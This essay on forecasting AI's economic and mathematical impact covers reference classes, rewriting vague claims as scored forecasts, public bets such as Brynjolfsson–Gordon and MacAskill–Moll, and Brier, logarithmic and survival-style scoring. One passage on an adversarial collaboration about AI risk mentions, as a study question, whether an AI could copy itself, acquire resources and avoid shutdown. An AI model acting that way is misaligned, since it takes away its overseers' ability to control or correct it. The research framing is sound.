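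Studying only failures also can't show what causes them. MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* introduces an editorial, based on a university course, about why some of *MIT Technology Review*'s breakthroughs failed. This can help engineers avoid particular mistakes, but to show that a mistake causes failure, researchers would also have to check how many successful technologies involved the same mistake. Andrew Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* includes some of the successes that a list of flops leaves out. Odlyzko agrees that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but points out that computers and mobile phones surprised even some of their inventors and promoters.

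### Does AI belong with these technologies?

There was a reasonable case for putting generative AI in the trough, as Gartner did. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* described bosses of large companies who had spent money on AI and were frustrated by the slow results. In 2024, The Economist cited Census Bureau data showing that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year. But Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reported research suggesting that the trough might be shallower than many people expected.

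By late 2026, AI is a poor match for the technologies that never recovered, such as The Economist's examples of Web3, carbon nanotubes and a 3D printer in every home. Millions of people use AI every day, programmers write software with it, and even Marcus, a prominent sceptic, accepts that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with Claude's help. Investors may still be disappointed, as the fall in share prices that month suggests, but there is no longer serious doubt that AI works and that people want it. Because we have already seen that outcome, a base rate for recovering from the trough adds little.

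The size of AI's economic effect is still an open question, even if AI is widely used. Cloud computing, social media and smartphones all spread during the productivity slump after 2004, though growth might have been even slower without them. Someone who predicted in 2005 that billions of people would adopt these technologies, and that productivity would therefore boom, would have been right about adoption but wrong about productivity.

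Three classes are defensible starting points for AI, although each measures a different outcome.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Share | Main weakness for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies in Gartner's trough (The Economist) | The technology rises again | About 40% | AI is already in wide use |
| Technology forecasts for ten or more years ahead (Mullins) | The event happens close to the forecast date | 37% | Many forecasts concerned a single invention, which is a smaller claim than a transformed economy |
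| Forecasts from 1967 about computers and communication (Albright) | Experts judge the forecast accurate | About 80% | All the forecasts come from one book |

The third class is the most favourable to AI, and a sceptic could object that people choose it only because they know computing did well. Albright attributed computing's record to steady trends in capability and cost that anyone could see in 1967, and AI's visible trends of the same kind are a better reason to choose the class. But a believer who uses that reason must include every technology that had such a trend, even if the trend later stopped, and nobody knows whether the rate would still be 80%.

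Believers sometimes prefer a fourth class, general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, nearly all of which had enormous effects. But people usually give a technology that name after it has changed the economy, so the class contains few failures. To make it usable, we would need a list of technologies that people called general-purpose while they were still new.

Defining technologies broadly also makes recovery look more common, because the success of any one member counts as a recovery for the whole category. If "AI" is one technology that began in the 1950s, it has been through several slumps and has come back each time. The record is more mixed if expert systems, neural networks and language models are counted separately: expert systems fell far short of their forecasts, neural networks succeeded late and the economic effect of language models is undecided.

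The best reference class for the open question would be technologies that were already in wide use and that people at the time expected to raise productivity greatly. A technology would count as a success if measured productivity rose by a stated amount by a stated date. None of the studies above counted how often this happened, so any starting number for AI's economic effect is partly a guess. A forecaster should give a range and name the reference classes it came from.

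The choice of starting probability can matter more than the evidence that follows. Suppose one forecaster takes 40% from the trough as the chance that AI will meet some agreed economic target, and another takes 80% from the computing forecasts. To reach 90% confidence, the first needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5, which raises the odds from 2:3 to 9:1, while the second needs a ratio of only 2.25. If both then see the same evidence, with a ratio of 3, the first moves to 67% and the second to 92%.

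## Rewriting a vague claim as a forecast

A 40% chance that AI will transform the economy means little until someone specifies what would count as a transformation. People who made a bet in August 2026 had to agree on such a description, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records their terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't.

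### The steps

1. Choose a measure. It can be close to what the claim means or easy to look up, and rarely both. The bettors chose real gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which has a long official record. A measure can also saturate. The share of companies using AI can't pass 100%, so once nearly all of them use it, the measure can't show whether the effects are still growing.
2. Choose a size. It should be bigger than anything likely to happen without AI, and the usual mistake is a threshold that ordinary fluctuations can cross. Output often rebounds after a deep recession, so the bettors measure growth from the previous peak.
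3. Set a deadline, and an earliest date if you have one in mind. In January 2026 the computer scientist Bill Gasarch expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about approximate solutions, by 2046. A proof came seven months later. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, graded this "right literally but wrong really", because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years.
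4. Name a source, including which release of the data counts. Sources close, as the betting market Intrade did, and statisticians revise their figures. Trading Economics' *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that the preliminary estimate had been 2.8%, so a forecast of "at least 2%" would have been right on one release and wrong on the next. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will use the government's third estimate, and no later revision can reopen a settled bet.
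5. State the chance that it never happens. People often give a date that silently assumes success. If someone sees a 30% chance of "never" and thinks that otherwise the event is as likely as not by 2035, the chance by 2035 is half of 70%, or 35%.
6. Name who decides doubtful cases. The bettors agreed on a neutral arbiter but left the choice of person until later. That is risky, because once a dispute starts each side will want someone sympathetic.
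7. Write down what would change your mind before the deadline, and by how much. A common failure is to list only the final outcome, which leaves nothing to learn from in the meantime.

The odds imply a threshold probability. MacAskill's side risks $1 to win $4, which is worthwhile only for someone who thinks explosive growth has more than a 20% chance. Moll's side should think the chance is lower than that, but the bet doesn't show how far either side's estimate is from 20%.

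### Four statements about productivity

Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that productivity data won't show the AI boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. Messer predicts a huge but delayed effect and gives a condition for it, but no way to measure whether companies have met that condition. If the productivity figures stay weak, Messer can say that companies haven't started building.

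The general claim that "AI will disappoint for some years and then transform the economy" can be rewritten in terms of US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in the nonfarm business sector. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, this has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947. "Disappoint" could mean that annual growth stays below 2.5%, and "transform" that it averages at least 3.5% over five years. Output per hour doubles about every 32 years at 2.2% growth and about every 20 years at 3.5%.

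The probabilities below are invented. The five-year period can't start before the end of 2026.

| Statement | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Growth averages below 2.5% a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029 | 80% | 90% |
| A five-year period of at least 3.5% a year is complete by the end of 2036 | 35% | 5% |
| Such a period is complete by the end of 2046 | 60% | 15% |
| If so, the industries that used AI most grew at least 1 percentage point a year faster in that period than those that used it least | 80% | 50% |

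The believer also gives a 30% chance that no such period ever comes, which leaves 10% for after 2046. Nobody can score the 30%, but having stated it, the believer can't treat every missed date as a postponement. To finish the rewrite, the two of them would choose the data release, name a person to rank industries by AI use, and decide in advance whether a war or a recession would excuse a missed forecast.

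The believer and the sceptic almost agree about the years to 2029 but disagree much more about 2036, so disappointing early results will give readers very little evidence about which of them is right.

The rewrite also exposes a weakness in the original sentence, which predicts both disappointment and transformation. Suppose the believer gives early disappointment an 80% chance, and transformation by 2046 a 55% chance if the early years do disappoint. The chance of both is then 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. If the original sentence is meant to come true by 2046, a believer who states it confidently is more likely to be wrong than right on these numbers.

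The rewrite includes the statement about industries because productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. For the last step, a believer who relies on the J-curve could write that three years of weak growth after AI investment levels off would lower their estimate from 60% to 30%.

### The bet on US productivity in the 2020s

Erik Brynjolfsson made a forecast of this kind in a bet with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who doubts that digital technology can match the inventions of 1870 to 1970. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, Brynjolfsson predicted that productivity in private businesses outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) reports that the loser will give $400 to GiveWell charities. Brynjolfsson called the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's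 *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

Gordon objected that 1.8% was out of line with the historical record, pointing out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s (McAfee, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, 2026).

Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2.2% covers the 6.75 years from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. The growth that would bring the ten-year average down to exactly 1.8% is roughly:

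(10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.2) / 3.25 = 0.97% a year

So Gordon wins only if growth averages less than about 1% a year until the end of 2029. Even if growth returned to the 1.1% of the 2010s, Brynjolfsson would be slightly ahead, although revisions to the data could reverse such a small lead. According to McAfee, Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory in early 2026. In August, before the third-quarter figures came out, Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* showed a 66% chance that Brynjolfsson would win, based on only 14 forecasters.

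The bet specifies a size and two dates, which is more than most forecasts do, but its one-sentence prediction doesn't specify whether "productivity" means labour productivity or total factor productivity. Gordon's 1.1% must refer to labour productivity, since total factor productivity grew much more slowly in those years. The choice matters because the two measures can differ widely. In the year to early 2026, according to Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5%, while total factor productivity grew by 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard companies were working their existing staff and equipment.

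Even labour productivity is an estimate. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, notes that statisticians calculate it from separate data on spending, prices and hours, all prone to error and revision.

The bet is also a poor test of AI. One of Brynjolfsson's three reasons for optimism in 2021 was government spending and low interest rates. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on overall productivity growth so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Daniel Rock, who worked on the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, attributes the pickup to the machine learning of the 2010s. Gordon could therefore lose the bet even if language models contributed almost nothing.

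The bet also doesn't show how confident either man was. Long Bets allows only even odds, so Brynjolfsson would have taken the bet whether he was 51% or 99% confident of winning. Gwern Branwen's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* attributes the site's near-total inactivity over a decade to this rule and to the lack of any return on the money staked.

Questions with shorter time horizons can supply probabilities and be answered sooner. In 2020, Metaculus asked whether US labor productivity would grow by 2% or more in 2025 (*will the annual rate of US labor productivity growth*). Its forecasters' final probability was 42%. The St. Louis Fed's FRED database puts growth that year at 2.3% (*Nonfarm Business Sector*).

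### Two statements about P versus NP

P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every possible group. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

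In late November 2026, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt "in my bones" that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". OpenAI had just proved a limit on how fast computers can multiply matrices (grids of numbers), and Aaronson had never expected such a limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Eight days later, Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) repeated a belief he had held for years: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

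| Part | Aaronson | Fortnow |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A proof that P ≠ NP | A proof, without saying which way |
| Deadline | "Not far" | The end of his life |
| Probability | None | None |
| What would show it to be wrong | No date is late enough | A valid proof while he is alive |

Both statements are about an unusually clear event, because mathematicians agree on the formal problem. Aaronson's needs more added because it has no deadline, and he could still call a proof "not far" in 2040. Fortnow's could be proved wrong tomorrow, so it mainly needs a probability and a calendar date. The date would replace his lifetime, because nobody knows when that will end and he could not take part in the scoring afterwards.

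With invented numbers, the rewritten statements might be:

- Aaronson: there is a 60% chance that someone will publish a valid proof that P ≠ NP by the end of 2028.
- Fortnow: there is a 95% chance that nobody will publish a valid proof of either P ≠ NP or P = NP by the end of 2050.

The two statements now conflict. Fortnow's implies that the chance of any proof by 2050 is at most 5%, so the chance of the proof in Aaronson's statement by 2028 is also at most 5%, but in Aaronson's statement it is 60%.

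Aaronson and Fortnow would still have to agree on what makes a proof valid. Aaronson assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, and both companies have backed up results with proofs in Lean. But as Gasarch points out, people can mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so the computer may verify a different theorem from the one they intended. The two could avoid this by agreeing now on how to state P ≠ NP in Lean. They could also name an arbiter for odd cases, such as a proof that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether P equals NP.

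Fortnow is pessimistic because researchers have no good approach to ruling out every possible fast algorithm. He compares pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A commenter, Patrick, replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days. If so, a forecast about one lifetime would have to hold through the equivalent of centuries of human research. Fortnow could answer by saying how much of his 95% confidence depends on research staying slow.

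Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow had written down beforehand what would change his mind, which makes recent events harder to interpret. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Researchers had considered it a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson became more confident that week, while Fortnow wrote ten days after the proofs that his beliefs had not wavered.

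Aaronson and Fortnow could prepare better for the next result, which might be a proof that P ≠ PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems that computers can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Any proof of P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, so someone who gives P ≠ NP a 60% chance by 2028 must give P ≠ PSPACE at least 60%. If 2028 passed with neither proved, that would count against Aaronson's view. Fortnow could say in advance how far his 95% should fall if only P ≠ PSPACE were proved.

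### When the outcome is decades away

For distant outcomes, forecasters can look for early signs, but a sign is useful only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is. For example, the believer who gives a 60% chance of a transformed economy by 2046 and the sceptic who gives 15% could each estimate how likely it is that AI-heavy industries will clearly pull ahead of other industries by 2030.

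| | Chance of the sign | Transformation if it appears | Transformation if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| Sceptic | 25% | 30% | 10% |

These numbers are consistent with their overall views, which are 60% for the believer (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%) and 15% for the sceptic (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10%). If the sign appears, the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 40, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 20. If both had given the sign a 50% chance, the gap might have grown or shrunk, but on average it would have stayed at 45 points.

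The last two columns give answers to conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if something else happens first. Such questions can show where a disagreement lies. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and skilled forecasters to predict the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but even under rapid progress they expected GDP to grow by only about 3.5% a year.

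Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Another impressive model would therefore do little to settle their dispute. The number of companies that find it profitable to hand tasks to AI would be better evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes a similar case, in which Daron Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel but with different inputs. Acemoglu concluded that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel concluded that it would add 0.5 to 1.3 points. Economists can check some of those inputs, such as the share of tasks worth automating, long before they can measure AI's effect on productivity growth.

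At most one of the three scenarios will come about, so nobody can score the conditional forecasts for the other two.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The median probability was 20% in the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most.

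Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1 point of the roughly 20-point gap. Counting in points hides some movement, because a sceptic who went from 0.12% to 1.2% would be ten times as worried but only about one point closer to the other group. Still, the result suggests that much of the dispute is about what happens after 2030. The groups were closer on a broader question, the chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, which they put at 40% and 30%. Severe harm included extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being.

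Kokotajlo and two of his co-writers on *AI 2027* made a similar comparison with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon and thought it might still fail at some mundane tasks, so neither result would favour one side. But Kokotajlo's side expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AIs automate AI research, and the world to change radically within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year, as with electricity or the internet. To test this disagreement, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as automated AI research and then predict how much faster AI will improve in the year or two after that point.

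Bets can also cover distant outcomes, but the longer a bet runs, the more it matters what the money could have earned elsewhere. MacAskill and Moll trusted each other to pay rather than tying up their money, and they adjust the payments for inflation. If humans went extinct, nobody could collect on a bet that they would, so the sceptic can pay first and get back a larger sum if humanity still exists at the deadline.

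### Do precise questions miss what matters?

Some people who make vague claims reasonably object that a precise question replaces what they care about with whatever is easy to measure. *The Coming Productivity Growth* notes that GDP leaves out free services such as Wikipedia, so AI could improve people's lives in ways that productivity figures would miss. The P versus NP statements have the same problem. As Computational Complexity explains, someone could prove P = NP with an algorithm too slow to use. P ≠ NP could also be true while ordinary programs solve the problems people care about. In either case, we would learn little from the answer to the formal question about what computers can do in practice.

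It helps to ask several questions that rely on measures with different flaws. Productivity statistics miss free services, but researchers can ask people how much money they would accept to give one up, as Brynjolfsson and others have done in experiments. The answers are imperfect too, but they can value a service that has no price. If AI had no visible effect on either measure by 2036, someone who still thought it had transformed the economy would have to say where else the effect should appear.

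A forecaster can also estimate how likely the precise question is to give the wrong answer. The believer might add that productivity growth has a 15% chance of staying below 3.5% even though most economists agree that AI has transformed the economy. To make this estimate checkable, the believer and the sceptic could name a panel of economists now, have them vote on the original vague claim in 2036, and forecast the vote. The panel's standards may drift, as people's standards for intelligence have, so its members should write down today what they would count as a transformation.

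## Scoring forecasts and counting delay as evidence

If a believer gives a 60% chance that the economy will be transformed by 2046 and a sceptic gives 15%, neither has ruled out either result, but a score can measure whose probability was closer to the outcome. If they have also said when they expect the transformation, each year without it before 2046 is evidence about whether it is coming.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

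The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − x)²

A lower Brier score is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). That version adds the squared gap between forecast and outcome for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

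The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. Again, lower is better.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. To see why the Brier score qualifies, take a forecaster who believes q but states p. The score she should expect is

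q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, because it depends only on her belief. The other term reaches its minimum, zero, when p = q. Her expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). It is lowest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is true only when p = q.

The plain gap between p and x is a simpler score, but it lacks this property. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so should expect a gap of 0.42, but she can cut that to 0.30 by saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration worsens her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

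The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), and it reported the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an event that happened in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, so both forecasts look like near-total failures. Their logarithmic scores are 3.77 and 2.45, a wider gap that reflects the almost four times higher probability the experts gave. Anyone who had said 0% would have a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score, and their average logarithmic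 score would stay infinite however well they forecast afterwards. The logarithmic score is therefore better at distinguishing a 1% forecast of catastrophe from a 0.01% forecast, but forecasters scored this way should never give 0% casually.

The Institute also runs ForecastBench, a leaderboard that compares the forecasts of language models with those of people. It adopted a rescaled Brier score as the leaderboard's main measure in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The change left the ranking the same but slightly moved the date at which a straight line through the models' scores reaches human parity, so anyone who forecasts a future score should say which scale they mean.

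### Comparison with a baseline

Someone who forecasts whether the sun will rise can earn a perfect score without skill. To judge a score, we need to compare it with what a simple baseline forecast would have scored on the same questions.

Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time, as a long-run average might suggest, would have scored 0.44. The 20% is the fairer baseline, since nobody knew beforehand that it would rain on exactly three occasions.

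Forecasters often turn this comparison into a skill score:

skill = (baseline's score − forecaster's score) / (baseline's score − perfect score)

A perfect Brier score is 0, so the skill here is (0.44 − 0.19)/0.44, or 57%. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes this as a "proportion of the total gain in accuracy" that a perfect forecast would bring. A forecaster who matches the baseline has zero skill, and one who does worse has negative skill.

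Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the score inside them is proper. For example, a forecaster might believe 50% on a single question where the baseline is 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline's score is only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the forecaster's error. Her expected skill is −0.64 if she states 50%, but it reaches its maximum of 0.14 if she states about 16%. The advantage of misstating a belief fades as the number of independent questions grows, but major forecasts about AI are few. For them, subtracting one score from the other is safer than dividing, because the forecaster can't affect the baseline's score, so subtracting it gives her no reason to misstate her belief.

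Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. On these, individual superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that nothing changes would have missed the Olympiad gold. Forecasts about AI should therefore be compared with both baselines, and someone who predicts a break in the trend should get credit only if their score beats the trend rule's.

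### How much an empty year counts

To treat delay as evidence, a forecaster needs two numbers. Let p be the chance that the event ever happens, and let S(t) be the chance that it is still to come at time t if it ever will. If nothing has happened by t, Bayes' rule gives

chance that it ever happens = pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the event will happen but has not happened yet. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that it never happens.

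Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, used this rule to study how hope changes as people search. In their main example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. The same numbers apply to someone who gives a technology an 80% chance of arriving within eight years, spread evenly over those years, and a 20% chance of never arriving.

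| Empty years so far | Chance that it ever arrives | Chance that it arrives next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

You can check the table by imagining ten equally likely boxes, eight for the years and two for "never". After four empty years, six boxes remain and four of them are years, so the chance that the event ever arrives has fallen from 8/10 to 4/6. Next year is one of those six boxes, so the chance of arrival next year has risen from 1/10 to 1/6. After seven empty years, one year and two "never" boxes remain, and both chances are 1/3.

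A believer who says after each disappointment that the breakthrough is closer than ever can be right that the chance of it coming in the next year has risen. But the chance that it ever comes has dropped, so a believer who started at 80% can't still claim that figure.

People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students one problem about the desk and one about waiting for a bus that might have stopped running, and none got a full set of numbers right. On 43 of the 122 answer forms, students reasoned that the long-run chance stayed fixed however long the search had failed. One wrote that the chance was "80%, and that's it!" When Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, more than half the answers in one survey of 109 students were right. None of those students then solved the bus problem. Waiting for a technology is much more like waiting for a bus than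 searching a desk, so the boxes are worth writing out.

If the believer sets no deadline, S(t) stays at 1 and the formula reduces to p, so belief is still 80% after four or four hundred years without an arrival. But keeping S(t) at 1 for four years also means assigning zero probability to an arrival in those years. A believer who treats every delay as irrelevant therefore can't claim to have predicted the arrival when it comes.

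Believers can expect a long wait without making this mistake. Suppose one is 80% sure that the technology will ever arrive, and thinks that if it does, it is as likely as not to take more than a century. If the chance per year is steady, ten years without it should lower that belief only to 79%, but the believer must also accept that the chance of arrival in those ten years was only about 5%. Another believer might predict early disappointment and so put the whole 80% in years five to eight, split evenly. Belief then stays at 80% through the first four years without the technology, but falls to 75% after the fifth, 67% after the sixth and 50% after the seventh.

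People who are certain that something exists also won't doubt it when it takes a long time to appear. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Because he gives this a probability of 1, each empty bust raises the chance that the pearl is in the next one but never makes him doubt the theory. A forecaster who always gives a missing insight a 3.4% chance of coming in the next year also assumes that it certainly exists. If she is only 80% sure that it exists, twenty years without it should reduce this to 67%.

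### The believer and the sceptic over eight years

A sceptic gives the technology a 20% chance of ever arriving, also spread evenly over the eight years. The last column gives the likelihood ratio.

| Result | Believer gave it | Sceptic gave it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the first four years | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 for the sceptic |
| Arrival in year five | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 to 1 for the believer |
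| Nothing in all eight years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 for the sceptic |

A reader who began with equal trust in both would shift only modestly after four empty years, to 60% on the sceptic's side. An arrival in year five would then leave the reader 80% on the believer's side, which is odds of 4 to 1. Those odds already take account of the empty years. Measured from the end of year four, the arrival favours the believer by 6 to 1, and dividing by the sceptic's earlier odds of 1.5 to 1 gives 4 to 1.

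The logarithmic score gives the same comparison by subtraction. After four empty years the believer has scored 0.51 and the sceptic 0.11. The gap, 0.41 when calculated from the unrounded scores, is the logarithm of 1.5. A believer who gives no dates can't fill in a column of this table, and so avoids the 1.5 to 1 loss but also can't get the 4 to 1 gain.

### Forecasts that are still open

At the end of year four, nobody knows whether or when the technology will arrive. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They call such data right-censored, meaning they know only that the event "had not happened up to a certain time" (*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, 2023).

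Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, propose applying the same cut-off to the forecast as to the data. The grader merges every later date, along with "never", into a single outcome called "not yet", and then scores the forecast as usual. With the logarithmic score, this gives

score of an open forecast = −ln(chance the forecaster gave to "not yet")

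The believer's 0.51 and the sceptic's 0.11 are scores of this kind, so nobody has to wait until year eight to compare them.

Leaving out open forecasts can change which forecaster comes out ahead. Suppose the believer and the sceptic made the same forecasts about ten unrelated technologies, and after four years one has arrived. That one favours the believer by 4 to 1. Each of the nine open forecasts favours the sceptic by 1.5 to 1, which multiplies to about 38 to 1, so the full record favours the sceptic by nearly 10 to 1.

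Jonkers and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some established scores for open forecasts need not be proper. In their experiments, methods that calculated weights from the forecast being evaluated sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true probabilities. Their own method requires the cut-off to be unrelated to the timing of the event, given what the forecaster knew. Graders of AI forecasts can meet this condition by fixing the grading dates in advance. They violate it if a sceptic chooses to grade the week before a major release, or a believer waits until the week after.

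### Forecasts of a range of dates

A forecast of a whole range of dates implies an answer to many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the event will happen by the end of year one, by the end of year two, and so on. We can add up the Brier scores for all of them:

date score = sum over years k of (F(k) − x(k))²

Here F(k) is the stated chance that the event happens by the end of year k, and x(k) is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if not. Statisticians use a continuous version, the continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery suggest as a possible standard for forecasts of quantities. The table applies the yearly version to four forecasts over eight years.

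| Forecast | Score if it arrives in year five | Score if nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Believer: 10% each year | 0.84 | 2.04 |
| Sceptic: 2.5% each year | 2.83 | 0.13 |
| 80% on year six alone | 1.12 | 1.92 |
| 80% on year eight alone | 3.04 | 0.64 |

The person who bet on year six scores much better than the person who bet on year eight, because they missed by one year rather than three. The logarithmic score would give both an infinite penalty for an arrival in year five, since neither gave that year any chance. For forecasts that are still open, the grader stops adding at the present year. After four years without an arrival, the believer's total is 0.30 and the sceptic's is 0.02.

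Many people give only a range, such as "80% between 2030 and 2040". If they mean a 10% chance on each side, Gneiting and Raftery's interval score applies:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the range

α is the chance that the forecaster leaves outside the range, here 20%, so each year outside costs 10 points. An arrival in 2035 scores 10, the width of the range. An arrival in 2043 scores 10 + 30 = 40, which still beats the 50 points that a forecaster would get for the safe range of 2027 to 2077. A range with no upper end, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's "2045+", has infinite width and can't be scored this way. An event that never happens has no date to score, so the forecaster also needs to state the chance of "never" separately.

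### What a rolling deadline costs

Musk's yearly forecasts of self-driving cars can't be scored exactly, because he gave no probability. A hypothetical forecaster who gave an 80% chance of "within two years" every January, and was wrong each time, would score 0.64 on each forecast. Someone who always said 50% would get a better score of 0.25. To beat that on average, the 80% forecasts would have to come true more than 65% of the time.

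If the event finally happens in year ten, the last two of the ten yearly forecasts come true because their windows include that year. The first eight still count as misses, even if the forecaster says that persistence worked.

| Chance stated every January | Each of eight misses | Each of two hits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6.7% | 0.004 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

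The 6.7% is the two-year probability from the forecaster who puts the chance of finding a missing insight at 3.4% a year. She also moved her expected date back every January and was badly surprised in the end, yet she has the best average score. Scoring therefore penalises repeated overconfidence but hardly penalises honest revision of dates.

### Overlapping windows and small samples

The ten forecasts in the table overlap in time, so they are not ten separate tests. Two-year forecasts made in January 2027 and January 2028 both cover 2028, so a single event that year would make both come true, and a year without one would count against both.

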